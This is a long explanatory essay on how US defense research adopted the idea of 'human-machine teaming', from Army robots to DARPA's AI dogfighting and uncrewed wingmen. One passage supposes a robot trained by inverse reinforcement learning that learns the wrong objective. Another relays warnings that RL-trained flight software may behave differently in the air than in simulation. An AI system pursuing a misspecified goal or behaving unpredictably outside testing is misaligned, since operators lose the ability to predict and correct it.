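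*Ten Challenges* is an essay and reports no experiment showing that a machine that meets its challenges performs better. Lizza and colleagues had already given some of the same advice, asking for predictable behaviour, low effort and a machine that stayed quiet when appropriate. The Army's four buttons were an early attempt at challenges 2 and 5. Good designers who spent enough time with pilots might have arrived at much of the list without thinking about teams.

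### Ice on one wing

Klein and colleagues illustrate the ninth challenge with a cockpit example that shows what the team idea adds. Ice builds up unevenly on the wings, so one produces less lift than the other and the aircraft tends to roll. The autopilot corrects for this, and corrects harder as the ice thickens, so the aircraft still flies level and the crew notices nothing. Eventually the autopilot nears the limit of the correction it can apply, and the crew has to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to control, perhaps too late and without knowing why. Klein and colleagues say this general problem has played a part in several accidents and incidents.

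They object that an alarm set to sound when the correction passes a fixed threshold will usually sound too early, and become a nuisance, or too late to help. A human copilot would probably mention that the controls were getting heavy, and would choose a moment when the captain could listen. To do the same, the autopilot would need to measure how much difficulty it was having and estimate what the crew was attending to.

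A designer who saw the autopilot as a tool could still add a gauge showing how hard it was working, and that might prevent many of these accidents. But Klein and colleagues reject the advice, which designers sometimes hear, that good automation should be barely noticeable, because people need to think of the machine as a participant whose actions they have to follow. The two descriptions therefore lead to cockpits that differ in how noticeable the automation is.

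### Teamwork as a criticism of autonomy

The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the work behind *Ten Challenges* through a research alliance on decision-making, and Woods also had an IBM faculty award. Defense money therefore supported an argument that more independent machines could make coordination worse. It is unclear from the acknowledgement whether the sponsor asked for research on teams or the researchers already had the idea.

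Klein and colleagues contrasted their approach with early research that had focused almost entirely on making software agents more autonomous. Like Engelbart, they wanted to extend what people can do, and they pursued this aim using the vocabulary of teams. They used the term "team player" to criticize machines that left people out.

Several of the same researchers later turned the complaint into a method called coactive design. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues want machines to work "less like tools and more like teammates", and they centre the design on interdependence. The designer asks what each party needs from the other to do its part, instead of only dividing the tasks between them. In the iced-wing example, the designer would work out what the crew needs from the autopilot while it is still coping with the ice.

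A 2012 report on autonomy from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Matthew Johnson to publish "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" in 2013. They rejected the ideas that autonomy is a single quantity that a machine has more or less of, that scales of autonomy are a sound basis for planning research, and that a machine can take a person's place without changing the rest of the work. They argued that even a fully autonomous machine would have to work with people.

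## How Pentagon advisers made teaming a research goal, 2012 to 2021

David Woods, who helped write *Ten Challenges* and the "Seven Deadly Myths" essay, also served on the 12-member Defense Science Board task force whose 2012 report prompted the essay. The other members included academics, retired generals and admirals, and people from defense companies. Researchers had used the idea of teamwork to criticise military automation, and it now became part of the advice the Pentagon received on what to fund.

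### The case against levels of autonomy

In March 2010 the Pentagon's acquisition chief asked a Defense Science Board task force to look for "more aggressive application of autonomy" and to find out what was holding autonomy back. No one asked it about teams. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the task force replied that the Pentagon was thinking about autonomy in the wrong way. The armed services had spent a lot of time and money defining levels of autonomy. The task force called this work "counter-productive" because it focused attention on the computer rather than on the computer's collaboration with its operator.

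Many of these efforts relied on a scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who had meant it to describe how people and machines were dividing the work at a given moment. The services had turned its levels into stages for developers to advance through. But a drone can be at two levels at once, if it holds its course unaided while a person checks every image it sends, and the division of work can change during a flight.

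The task force itself claimed that a description had steered engineering. It argued that plans based on levels had produced brittle machines, which failed in unexpected conditions and needed extra staff to compensate. It had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies and heard from all the services, so its opinion carries some weight. But it did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't, and it also attributed the same staffing problems to commanders rushing drones into combat before anyone had worked out how to use them.

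The task force also believed that the word "autonomy" made some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action, and that this fear was slowing adoption. It preferred to tell them that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. Its talk of collaboration served partly to correct engineers and partly to reassure buyers.

### Dividing up a Predator patrol

The task force proposed that designers look at each system in three ways instead of using levels. A surveillance patrol by a Predator drone illustrates this approach.

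Designers would first decide, rank by rank, which mental work the computer should do for each person involved. A pilot steers the aircraft, a sensor operator points the camera, a team leader plans and replans the mission, and a commander judges the wider situation. Most existing automation helped only the pilot and sensor operator.

They would then consider each phase of the mission, because the best division of work between people and software changes along the way. Software might handle take-off and the routine part of the flight, people might take the initiative when a new target appears, and software might sort the recordings on the way home. The task force estimated that the military could cut Predator operating costs by 30 per cent by letting the aircraft take off and land itself.

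Finally, designers would check five trade-offs in which more autonomy can improve one part of the system and damage another.

| Trade-off | Possible gain | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Best result or resilience | More precise results in situations the designers understood | Failure when something surprising happens |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | Less computation | The system keeps following a plan that no longer fits |
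| Central or distributed control | Decisions made at the right rank | Heavy costs of coordination |
| Local or overall view | Detail where it is needed | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Short-term or long-term goals | People can concentrate on the mission | Collaboration breaks down |

The Predator was an example of the fourth problem. It collected so much data that the military needed 30 per cent more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. A scale of autonomy would not have revealed this, because the aircraft itself worked well.

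### Too little use and too little trust

The task force wrote of augmentation as well as collaboration. It said the true value of uncrewed systems was to "extend and complement human capability", not to replace people directly. It cited *Ten Challenges* and listed predictability, directability and common ground as a major challenge for research. It also observed that studies of human-robot teams were largely repeating older studies of human teams.

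The task force's practical examples often involved using fewer people. Two soldiers usually operated a small drone, one flying it and the other watching the video. The task force said existing software could plan the search and flag objects of interest, so that one part-time operator could manage several drones. The software would let the remaining soldier do more, but it would also replace the other one.

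The task force treated operators' lack of trust as an obstacle to remove, and recommended training to "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". Calibrating trust would also mean teaching people when to distrust a machine. The task force did list over-trust as a warning sign and linked more autonomous platforms to deaths from friendly fire, but its main recommendations addressed too little trust. This emphasis probably came more from the acquisition chief's question than from any idea of teamwork, because a panel that is asked why the military uses too little autonomy will tend to look for reasons people hold back.

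### From advice to budgets

The task force wanted a coordinated research programme with four priorities: trusted collaboration between people and systems, machine perception, large-scale teaming of crewed and uncrewed systems, and better testing. The Pentagon's Autonomy Community of Interest, which coordinates research across the services, organised its work under four closely matching headings. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) put the Pentagon's autonomy research funding at $149 million in the fiscal year 2015 budget.

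The area for "human/autonomous system interaction and collaboration" had calibrated trust as its first goal, a more balanced aim than the task force's call to build trust. Its other goals were shared perception and smooth handovers of work between people and machines. The word "teaming" appeared in the name of a different area, "scalable teaming of autonomous systems", which mainly concerned groups of machines coordinating with each other.

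Much of the funding was older than the categories the Pentagon sorted it into. Before the task force finished gathering information in October 2011, a manager from the Office of Naval Research briefed it on the Navy's Science of Autonomy programme. Bornstein later listed the same programme under scalable teaming and placed an existing Army robotics alliance under machine perception.

The Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative is a more likely case of the wording coming before the funding. In *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems*, Zacharias (2015) told a House subcommittee that in late 2013 the Pentagon set aside $15 million a year for three years and had its laboratories compete for it. Seven projects won. In one, an operator could "call a play", as a coach does, and software would work out how a group of air, ground and sea vehicles should carry it out.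 Another tried to use operators' decisions and physiological signals to estimate how much they trusted a machine.

Other projects aimed at greater independence. One was developing three small drones to find and track a target without user input. The Army's Autonomous Squad Member was a ground robot intended to choose new goals for itself in unexpected situations. An AI safety researcher would want to know which goals it might choose. Bornstein's summary of the project instead describes research on helping soldiers understand the robot's intentions and plans. He did list the safety of systems that learn and change their behaviour as a lasting gap for the whole field, but that question fell to the people who worked on testing.

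The pilot initiative came about a year after the 2012 report and was consistent with its advice, so the report plausibly influenced it. However, the initiative's $15 million a year was only about a tenth of the 2015 total, and the money came through a separate Pentagon effort to coordinate laboratories.

Zacharias, then the Air Force's chief scientist, told Congress that the service's research followed the Board's framework, "if not explicitly acknowledging its specific structure and nomenclature". He described the five trade-offs as "simply good systems engineering". This could mean that the Air Force had taken up the Board's ideas without using its terms. It could equally mean that the Air Force was doing what it would have done anyway and had matched its projects to the recommendations when Congress asked. Zacharias had also briefed the task force that made those recommendations.

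### "Autonomous Horizons"

By June 2015 the U.S. Air Force had adopted the new vocabulary in the subtitle of *Autonomous Horizons: Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a report by Zacharias's predecessor, Mica Endsley. Endsley drew on about four decades of automation research, which had found that people who supervise a machine lose track of what is happening and are slow to step in when it fails. Other findings were that automation often adds work at the busiest moments and that computer advice can slow decisions without improving them. Since no machine would work perfectly in every situation for the foreseeable future, she concluded that the machine had to be designed as "an effective teammate".

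In her preface, Endsley also promised "tools" that would improve airmen's awareness and decisions, and a later chapter is about "symbiotic" systems. She did not treat these terms as mutually exclusive. She also brought back levels of autonomy, three years after the Board had told the Pentagon to abandon them. She applied them to separate functions and let them change during a mission, which answered part of the Board's objection.

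One of her recommendations concerned when a computer should speak up. If it recommends a course of action first, people tend to be drawn towards its mistakes. It does better to wait until the person has decided and then point out problems. Zacharias, in *Autonomous Horizons*, a 2016 slide presentation named after Endsley's report, included some arithmetic that helps explain why. Suppose a person is right 90 per cent of the time and a machine 85 per cent. If they work separately and one right answer is enough, they fail only when both are wrong:

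1 − (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.985

If the person has to work from the machine's output, both have to be right:

0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

The second arrangement is worse than the person alone. The calculation assumes that the person's errors and the machine's are unrelated, and for the first arrangement it also assumes that someone can tell which answer is right. Still, it shows that adding a capable machine can lower performance if the work is arranged badly. A designer who thought of the machine as a tool could use the same result.

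Officials applied this loose vocabulary to very different machines. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands it back to the pilot. The U.S. Air Force report gives it as an example of full autonomy, in which the human can neither guide the system nor intervene. Five months later, Zacharias told Congress that it showed how a focus on "human-machine teaming" could build acceptance. By then the system had saved two pilots. The Air Force had paid for a two-year study of trust in it and was starting a four-year study of the pilots who flew with it. Whether pilots will leave such a system switched on is worth studying regardless of what the system is called.

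Endsley's report came after the pilot initiative and a 2013 Air Force laboratory strategy that already listed "human-agent teaming" as a goal. It gave a fuller argument for work the Air Force was already funding. The next volume in *Autonomous Horizons*, by Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019), is some 400 pages long, with a section of about ten pages on human-system teaming and training and long chapters on the machine's own functions and design.

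### Collaboration and combat teaming

Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, brought the vocabulary to a much larger audience when he described the Third Offset Strategy in December 2015. The first "offset" had used tactical nuclear weapons to make up for the size of the Soviet army, and the second had used precision weapons and stealth. According to Zacharias, Work's strategy had five building blocks, two of which paired people with machines.

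Work gave the F-35 helmet, which lets the pilot see in every direction, as his example of human-machine collaboration. His examples of human-machine combat teaming were the Army's Apache helicopter with the Gray Eagle drone and the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton drone. Zacharias described the first category as teaming with systems that help people decide, and the second as teaming with platforms such as drones. He added the Pilot's Associate to the first category, about 25 years after that project ended without a working cockpit system.

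The two categories raise different problems. A pilot may still reject bad advice, but a drone that misunderstands its part in an attack may already be in the wrong place by the time anyone notices. Work put wearable electronics and exoskeletons under a separate heading, "assisted human operations", which kept augmentation of the body apart from both kinds of partnership. Most of his examples were equipment that the services were already flying or buying, which had clearly been funded before it was given the label.

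Publication dates are a poor guide to who influenced whom in these years, because officials were using the Defense Science Board's ideas before the Board published them. The Board began a second autonomy study in 2015 and published the report in 2016. The study's instructions returned to the machine's independence, with questions about which activities still needed a human and how to expand the use of autonomy. Zacharias was still waiting for the report when he gave his presentation, and he suggested that people could infer some of its conclusions from Work's speech. He also showed a slide from the Board that called for "effective man-machine teaming", with shared goals and joint training.

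### The National Academies' 57 objectives

The Air Force Research Laboratory next asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study human-AI teaming. The laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing wanted help with its research agenda, and a committee of 11 began work in May 2021 with nine months to finish. The laboratory paid for the study through a contractor, the Wright Brothers Institute. The Academies board that oversaw the study also had grants from NASA, the Army Research Laboratory and two professional societies, according to the front matter of the Academies' report, *Human-AI Teaming* (2022).

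The word "teaming" came from the committee's sponsor. According to the National Academies, the committee's instructions were to find gaps in knowledge about "effective human-machine teaming necessary to achieve future Air Force mission capability". The instructions also excluded robots and the pairing of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and gave the human side priority over computer science. The committee could still criticise the idea of a team, but these instructions made it unlikely to recommend research on something else.

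Endsley chaired the committee and was its only direct link to the earlier reports, since none of the 2012 task force sat on it. Other members had long connections with the subject. Christopher Miller had worked on the Army's helicopter associate in the 1990s. Nancy Cooke and Nathan McNeese had run experiments with a "synthetic teammate", which the committee cited as evidence. Endsley and another member, Emilie Roth, also belonged to the board that oversaw the study. In a small field, much of this overlap would occur without any favouritism, but several of the people judging the idea had built careers on it.

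The National Academies committee considered whether to drop the idea. Ben Shneiderman had argued that the word "teammate" misleads users, and the committee saw merit in his arguments but "strongly" disagreed. It reasoned that a soldier relies on a helmet or a map, but the reliance is not mutual, whereas a person and an AI system can adjust to and cover for each other. The need to coordinate also grows as machines become more capable. The committee answered the objection that machines are not people by pointing out that soldiers already work in teams with animals. It also wanted humans to stay in charge.

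The committee admitted that AI systems of the time fell well short of being good teammates. It used the word as a target for research, which is easier to defend than using it as a description. But the committee adopted the comparison before anyone had tested it. The first research gap the National Academies report lists is that nobody knew whether models of human or animal teams suited human-AI teams at all.

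The National Academies committee set out 57 research objectives for the near, middle and far term. Some would have appeared however AI was described, such as making it easier to understand and reducing its biases. Others depend heavily on the idea of a team. One proposes research on AI as a manager that would assemble teams, swap members in and out, and warn people when their goals conflict. That proposal probably would not have come from thinking of AI as a tool. The committee based it partly on an experiment in which a synthetic teammate had subtly coached its human partners in coordination.

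The committee also discussed "goal alignment", meaning whether members of a large, scattered team have compatible goals as the situation changes. An AI safety researcher using the word "alignment" would first ask whether training had given the AI system the goal its developers intended. One of the committee's main reasons for wanting people and machines to work together was that it expected AI to remain poor at handling new situations. That was a judgement about the AI of 2021, and the argument weakens as systems improve.

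Researchers also helped create demand for the subject. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, recommended a sustained effort on human-AI teaming led by national laboratories. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) had campaigned for the commission's creation and was one of the two professional societies that supported the Academies board. By then the same community was advising the funders and carrying out the research, so it makes little sense to look for a single moment when the term "teaming" preceded the funding.

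### One term for many machines

Work's distinction did not last in everyday use. The Atlantic Council (2023) used "human-machine teaming" both for people working with partly self-directing vehicles and for people working with software that has no physical form. In *Human Machine Teaming*, a video for the Air Force Research Laboratory, Bowman (2024) defined the term as combining human and machine performance in a way that extends the operator's capabilities, which had been Engelbart's aim. Bowman added that the goal was "human-machine symbiosis over time", using Licklider's word.

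In its review of 2025, a technical committee on human-machine teaming wrote in Aerospace America that the field was becoming a "mainstream contributor for defense". Its examples were rapid guidance for people making complex decisions and the use of human-machine teaming as the interface to AI algorithms. Both would have fitted under the older term "decision aids".

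## Army robots and Air Force wingmen built as teammates

Engineers building a teammate have to decide what it must be able to do, whereas advisers could use "teaming" loosely. The Army Research Laboratory worked on that question with ground robots for about ten years. The Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters, and DARPA did the groundwork by measuring whether pilots would trust software to fly for them.

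### A robot that could join a squad

In April 2010 the Army announced the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance under Jon Bornstein, who later presented the Pentagon's autonomy roadmap. The Army committed $63.2 million over five years, with an option to spend $66.5 million over another five, according to its article *Army leverages private industry, academia to advance robotics research* (2010). A parallel contract offered up to $90 million more to move results into other government programmes, according to Shephard Media's *General Dynamics Robotic Systems-led team awarded collaborative technology alliance agreement*. General Dynamics Robotic Systems led the eight partners, which included Boston Dynamics, Carnegie Mellon University and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. MIT joined later. In 2014 the Army extended the alliance to April 2020, and Boston Dynamics left soon after Google bought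 it.

At the launch, Bornstein compared the future robots to the dogs that soldiers work with, which are "part of the team". In the same announcement, he said he hoped the research would advance robots "as a tool for the Soldier". He mainly objected to how soldiers controlled robots at the time, with an operator at a screen telling the machine what to do. In AFCEA's *Army Taps Industry and Academia to Advance Robotics*, he said he wanted a robot that could be "a subordinate team member". By 2014 he was describing a shift from tool to teammate, and in 2018 his successor, Stuart Young, said the alliance was trying to go "from tools to teammates".

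The research agenda changed along with the wording. An earlier Army alliance, begun in 2001, had concentrated on getting vehicles to drive themselves and on how people commanded them. The new alliance added learning, reasoning and communication with soldiers. The idea of a teammate may have prompted these additions, but so may the earlier alliance's progress. Once a robot can drive itself, the obvious next problem is how to tell it where to go and what to do there.

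### "Tell me who comes out the back door"

Bornstein illustrated the goal with an order that a squad leader might give a soldier, to go to an observation point and "tell me who comes out the back door". The alliance had chosen this scenario in 2009, McNally (2014) reported in *Army robotics researchers look far into the future*. A soldier understands the order at once, but a robot that represents its surroundings only as distances and coordinates cannot identify a door or tell which side of a building is the back.

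The engineers therefore had to make the robot recognise objects and places by what they are. *US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance 2014 Capstone Experiment* (Childers, Lennon and colleagues, 2016) describes how a small wheeled robot did this in October 2014. Software labelled each pixel of the camera image as building, car, traffic barrel, grass and so on, then matched the labels to laser distance measurements to produce a map of named objects.

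One test order was to stay left of a building and drive to a traffic barrel behind it. The robot could see neither the barrel nor the back of the building. It predicted where the hidden walls were, assumed from the wording of the order that there was a barrel behind them, and planned a route to it. It updated its map as it drove and its view changed.

Soldiers also needed to communicate with the robot. An operator could use a tablet, a glove that detected gestures, or speech limited to a restricted set of commands. In one trial, researchers placed two barrels at equal distances from a building and told the robot to drive to the barrel near the building. The command could refer to either barrel, so the robot asked which one they meant, and the operator picked one on the tablet.

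Explaining the robot's behaviour partly meant giving the robot human concepts. In an interview with The Robot Report, Young said a robot might identify a place as a set of coordinates or the ten-thousandth rock, but a soldier wants to say "meet at the fruit stand". Young also argued that people cannot predict what a robot will do if it doesn't understand the world in their terms. The explanation in the 2014 experiment was basic. The tablet displayed the robot's map, its current order and the activity it was attempting, but did not give reasons for the robot's actions.

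### Learning what a soldier wants

The alliance came closest to inferring a commander's intent with inverse reinforcement learning. The software starts with a person's behaviour and works out what reward would explain it, rather than learning from a reward that engineers specify.

The Army's researchers used a version called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the option they value most. For two routes, A and B, with rewards *R*(A) and *R*(B), the assumption is:

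*P*(A) / *P*(B) = exp[*R*(A) − *R*(B)]

Suppose a soldier steers the robot along a line of trees nine times and across open ground once. The software infers from this 9-to-1 ratio that the soldier values the tree route about 2.2 units (ln 9) more than the open ground. A practical system attaches rewards to terrain features rather than whole routes, so the robot can apply them in new places.

Army researchers taught a robot to keep to the edge of a road, or to use obstacles as concealment, with only a handful of remote-control demonstrations, according to AFCEA's *Technologies Come Together for Army Robots*. They also deliberately gave it bad instructions, corrected it as it drove, and found that it adapted immediately.

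The method infers a preference but not necessarily the reason for it. If a soldier keeps to the trees to stay out of the enemy's sight, the robot could learn to keep to the trees even when the enemy is hiding in them. It would then have learned the wrong objective, a problem AI safety researchers worry about in more capable systems.

Young recalled that the alliance first aimed for a "super-fancy cognitive architecture" that would connect general reasoning to the robot's measurements, and that this proved too difficult. He came to favour leaving the hard reasoning, the "why", to people and giving robots lower-level tasks.

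### What the robots could do

The 2014 experiment included 17 complete attempts at the back-door mission among a few buildings at an Army training site in Pennsylvania. An observer gave 11 of them full marks. In the other six, the robot hit or nearly hit a building, headed for the wrong building, and turned to the wrong door after a communications failure. Its software also crashed twice, and one of its computers shut down when the battery ran out.

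The missions were easier than the scenario suggests. Childers and colleagues chose steps the robot had managed in earlier tests, because they wanted to see whether it could carry them out in sequence. When the robot reached the building, it turned to the nearest door it had detected. The researchers then sent a person out through whichever door it was facing, whereas a real sentry has to watch the door that people actually use.

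In a separate test, a robot had to find a petrol can in a room, grasp it and lift it. It succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts. Successful attempts took about three and a half minutes when the can was in the middle of the room, and about eight when it was against a wall.

The alliance gave its closing demonstrations in Pittsburgh in October 2019. A tracked robot cleared debris from a path and took a bag out of a small case without help. A smaller robot nudged two sealed barrels to find out which was lighter, then moved that one so that soldiers could pass, according to AFCEA's *Perception, Manipulation and Teaming Generate Army Robotics Achievements*. A four-legged robot called LLAMA chose autonomously whether to climb over obstacles or walk around them. Defense Daily reported that the version due at the event was expected to reach 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, and carry 10 kilograms,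 a fraction of an infantry soldier's usual load.

These were advances in perception and handling objects, but a squad could not have taken the robots on patrol. Young said there was "still a lot of brittleness" in the combined system. He expected some of the perception software to reach the Army's first robotic combat vehicles in 2028, but said soldiers would initially drive the Army's robots by remote control. That would keep the operator at the screen, whom Bornstein had wanted to replace in 2010.

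### From "loyal wingman" to dogfights

The armed forces use the term "manned-unmanned teaming" for pairings such as the Apache helicopter and the Gray Eagle drone, an example Robert Work gave. The helicopter crew can watch the drone's video and direct its camera or flight path, which lets them see more but also gives them another machine to operate. A fighter pilot in combat has little attention to spare for this, so an uncrewed wingman has to do much more by itself.

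By 2019 the name "Loyal Wingmen" had caught on for drones that would fly with fighters and help them evade enemy aircraft and air defences. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) reported that military leaders described the F-35 pilot as something like a team captain. DARPA's new programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), aimed to increase pilots' trust in such machines.

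In *ACE*, DARPA describes a division of work that resembles a chain of command. A person may choose the strategy, targets and weapons, while software decides how each aircraft manoeuvres. DARPA began with dogfights, in which aircraft fight within sight of each other, and planned to move to longer ranges once pilots had learned to trust the software in dogfights.

In August 2020, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, according to Johns Hopkins APL. AI later flew a modified fighter, the X-62A VISTA, in real dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials said it performed well but would not disclose how often it won, citing national security. Edwards Air Force Base said safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

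### How ACE measured trust

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE in its early years, outlined a way to measure pilots' trust in the automation in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022). While automation handles the dogfight, the pilot gets a second job as mission commander, and an eye tracker on the helmet records how the pilot divides attention between the two. Pilots who distrust the automation are expected to keep checking the fight instead of concentrating on the commander's job. The measure is imperfect because pilots may also watch the fight out of habit or boredom with the other task.

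The company SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research, with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust*. In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, Taylor (2022) explains how SoarTech hoped to detect misplaced trust during a dogfight. The approach, which Taylor took from a 2020 study by Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada, compares three probabilities. *M* is the pilot's chance of succeeding by hand, *A* is the software's actual chance, and *T* is the pilot's estimate of the software's chance.

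- Over-trust: *T* > *M* > *A*
- Under-trust: *T* < *M* < *A*

Suppose a pilot would win 60 per cent of fights by hand and the software would win 50 per cent, but the pilot believes the software would win 75 per cent. The pilot will mistakenly hand over control. If the software would win 80 per cent but the pilot believes it would win 50, the pilot will mistakenly keep control.

The definitions leave out some mistakes. If the software would win 70 per cent of the time and the pilot believes it would win 95 per cent, neither definition applies, because handing over control is still the right choice. But that pilot may be too relaxed to notice when the software starts to lose.

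SoarTech could not observe trust (*T*) directly, so it planned to estimate it from heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements and whether the pilot took over the controls. In a virtual-reality cockpit, it tried three cues to correct misplaced trust: whether the aircraft was on the offensive or defensive, the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds and a warning of hard turns.

Pilots found the offensive-defensive indicator useful, although some wanted to see it only when they were in trouble. The chance of winning was difficult to compute, and the turn warning was not fully working during the evaluation. The software reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display down for people to follow it. Taylor points out that good calibration sometimes means telling pilots to trust the software less, which is awkward for a programme meant to increase trust.

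ACE also helped fund an experiment in the air. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) studied pilots during live combat manoeuvres with simulated autonomous control. The pilots did other combat tasks with and without a system that helped them direct their attention. They performed better, reported a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more when they had the system. The increase in trust is an improvement only if they had trusted the autonomy too little before, and a simulation of autonomy cannot show how much trust the real software would deserve.

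A study outside ACE shows how trust can lag behind performance. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 14 military pilots and 14 novices direct four simulated drones from an F-16 simulator. Software advised them whether each of five enemy radar signals was a real target or a decoy. Participants' trust ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 in missions that began with good advice and 2.4 in those that began with bad advice. In one mission the advice was wrong for the first three signals and right for the last two, yet trust was not significantly higher than in a mission where it was wrong throughout.

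Scielzo and Lin write that uncrewed wingmen are part of a shift from "tools to teammates". But the main decision for participants in their study was whether to follow a computer's recommendation, much as in the convoy experiments of the 2010s.

### The aircraft the Air Force is buying

The Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In June 2026 it awarded the first production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril, Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. By September it wanted a fleet of at least 500 by 2032, more than in other recent plans, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*.

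In early 2024, the Air Force planned to spend about $8.9 billion on the programme from fiscal 2025 to 2029. Frank Kendall, then its secretary, wanted each aircraft to cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35. At $25 million each, which is within that range, 500 aircraft would cost $12.5 billion, not counting weapons, further development and upkeep.

The programme has reached weapons testing. General Atomics' YFQ-42A became the first CCA to fire an air-to-air missile from an internal bay, aiming at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026). Anduril held a similar test in July, and a validation event was due in December (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026).

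A Lockheed Martin experiment with other jets offers the best clue to how a pilot might work with these aircraft. A human "battle manager" in one aircraft used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled jets, which then worked together against two mock enemies, TWZ reported. This fits the definition of a CCA that Scielzo and Lin cite from the Air Force's scientific advisers, who described it as an uncrewed aircraft that carries out high-level orders by itself, reduces the pilot's workload and costs less.

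Such an aircraft has some of the qualities of a teammate by the standard Lyons and colleagues set for a human-autonomy team. It has freedom to act, and it depends on the pilot for orders while the pilot depends on it for weapons. But a human wingman also questions a bad order, notices when the leader has missed something and helps work out a new plan. Neither the Lockheed experiment nor the advisers' definition requires any of that. "Supervised equipment" describes the aircraft more accurately for now, provided it is clear that the person supervises its goals rather than each turn it makes. Who must approve a shot also depends on the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons.

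*Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Air Force chose six companies for the mission software, separately from the aircraft. This should encourage competition and make poor software easier to replace, but it could undermine the predictability that *Ten Challenges* calls for. A pilot who has learned how one company's software behaves may have to start again when the Air Force installs another's, even though the aircraft looks the same.

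### Where the requirements came from

One test of what the word "teammate" contributed is whether someone who thought of the machine as a tool would have wanted the same features.

Treating the Army robots as teammates often led to research that building a better tool would not have required. Bornstein based the back-door mission on an order a leader would give a soldier, which led fairly directly to a robot that interprets "behind the building" and asks which barrel the operator means. A designer who wanted a better remote-controlled vehicle could have worked on the camera and controls instead. Object recognition is a weaker example because companies building self-driving cars needed it too.

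Much of the alliance's other work had more practical origins. Its robots climbed stairs and leapt over gaps because wheels and tracks cannot go everywhere soldiers can. The Army researcher Chad Kessens learned on an Army course that robots in the field sometimes tip over, and he began designing software to turn them upright, which soldiers would want whatever the robots were called.

Payload, cost and workload explain most of the requirements for the wingmen. The Air Force wants more missiles in the air without paying for more crewed fighters. One pilot cannot steer several jets in a fight, and an enemy may jam the radio links that remote control depends on, so the aircraft must be able to fly themselves. Even the research on trust follows from workload, because a pilot who constantly watches the software gains nothing from handing over the flying. The language of teaming may have made this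 research easier to fund, but DARPA had a good reason to do it anyway.

ACE's managers talked about trust, but they also worried about the software itself. Javorsek warned that systems trained entirely by reinforcement learning could be hard to explain and might behave differently in the air than in simulation. He wanted physical limits on what a system could do if testers could not predict its behaviour, and a redesign of the system or the tests if no such limits existed. He also pointed out that makers of self-driving cars had thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles of testing, while the Air Force had very few flight hours and one suitable aircraft, with two more coming soon. He proposed converting whole squadrons into test aircraft and counting the hours between the times a pilot had to take over.

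Those concerns resemble the ones an AI safety researcher would raise about an agent, but Javorsek came to them through flight testing, where engineers have long assumed that a new aircraft may do something its designers did not intend.

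## The synthetic teammate experiments and the studies that followed

From 2011 to 2016 the Office of Naval Research paid for experiments on three-member drone crews, some of which had a computer program as their pilot. The psychologist Nancy Cooke, who later sat on the National Academies committee, led the work. The researchers called the program a "synthetic teammate", and thinking of it as a teammate affected whom they compared it with and what they counted.

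### A crew of three

Cooke's laboratory in Arizona had studied human drone crews since 1997, when the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which had once supported Licklider and Engelbart, paid for its equipment. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the simulation, in which a crew has to photograph a series of targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and height limits at each target, the pilot flies the aircraft, and the photographer sets the camera.

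To get a good photograph, the crew members have to talk in a certain order. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer then reports whether the picture is good. The laboratory had a formula for how well a crew did this:

κ = (time from the navigator's information to the photographer's report) ÷ (time from the negotiation to the photographer's report)

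Suppose the pilot and photographer negotiate 60 seconds after hearing from the navigator, and the photographer reports a good picture 30 seconds later. The report comes 90 seconds after the navigator's message and 30 seconds after the negotiation, so the score is 90 ÷ 30 = 3. If they had negotiated 30 seconds before the navigator's message, and the report came 90 seconds after the message, the score would be 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75. A score below 1 means the crew negotiated too early.

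Many psychologists study a team's thinking by asking what its members know and whether their mental models match. Cooke and colleagues argued that the members' interaction is itself the team's thinking, because people who all know their jobs can still fail as a team if they share information too late.

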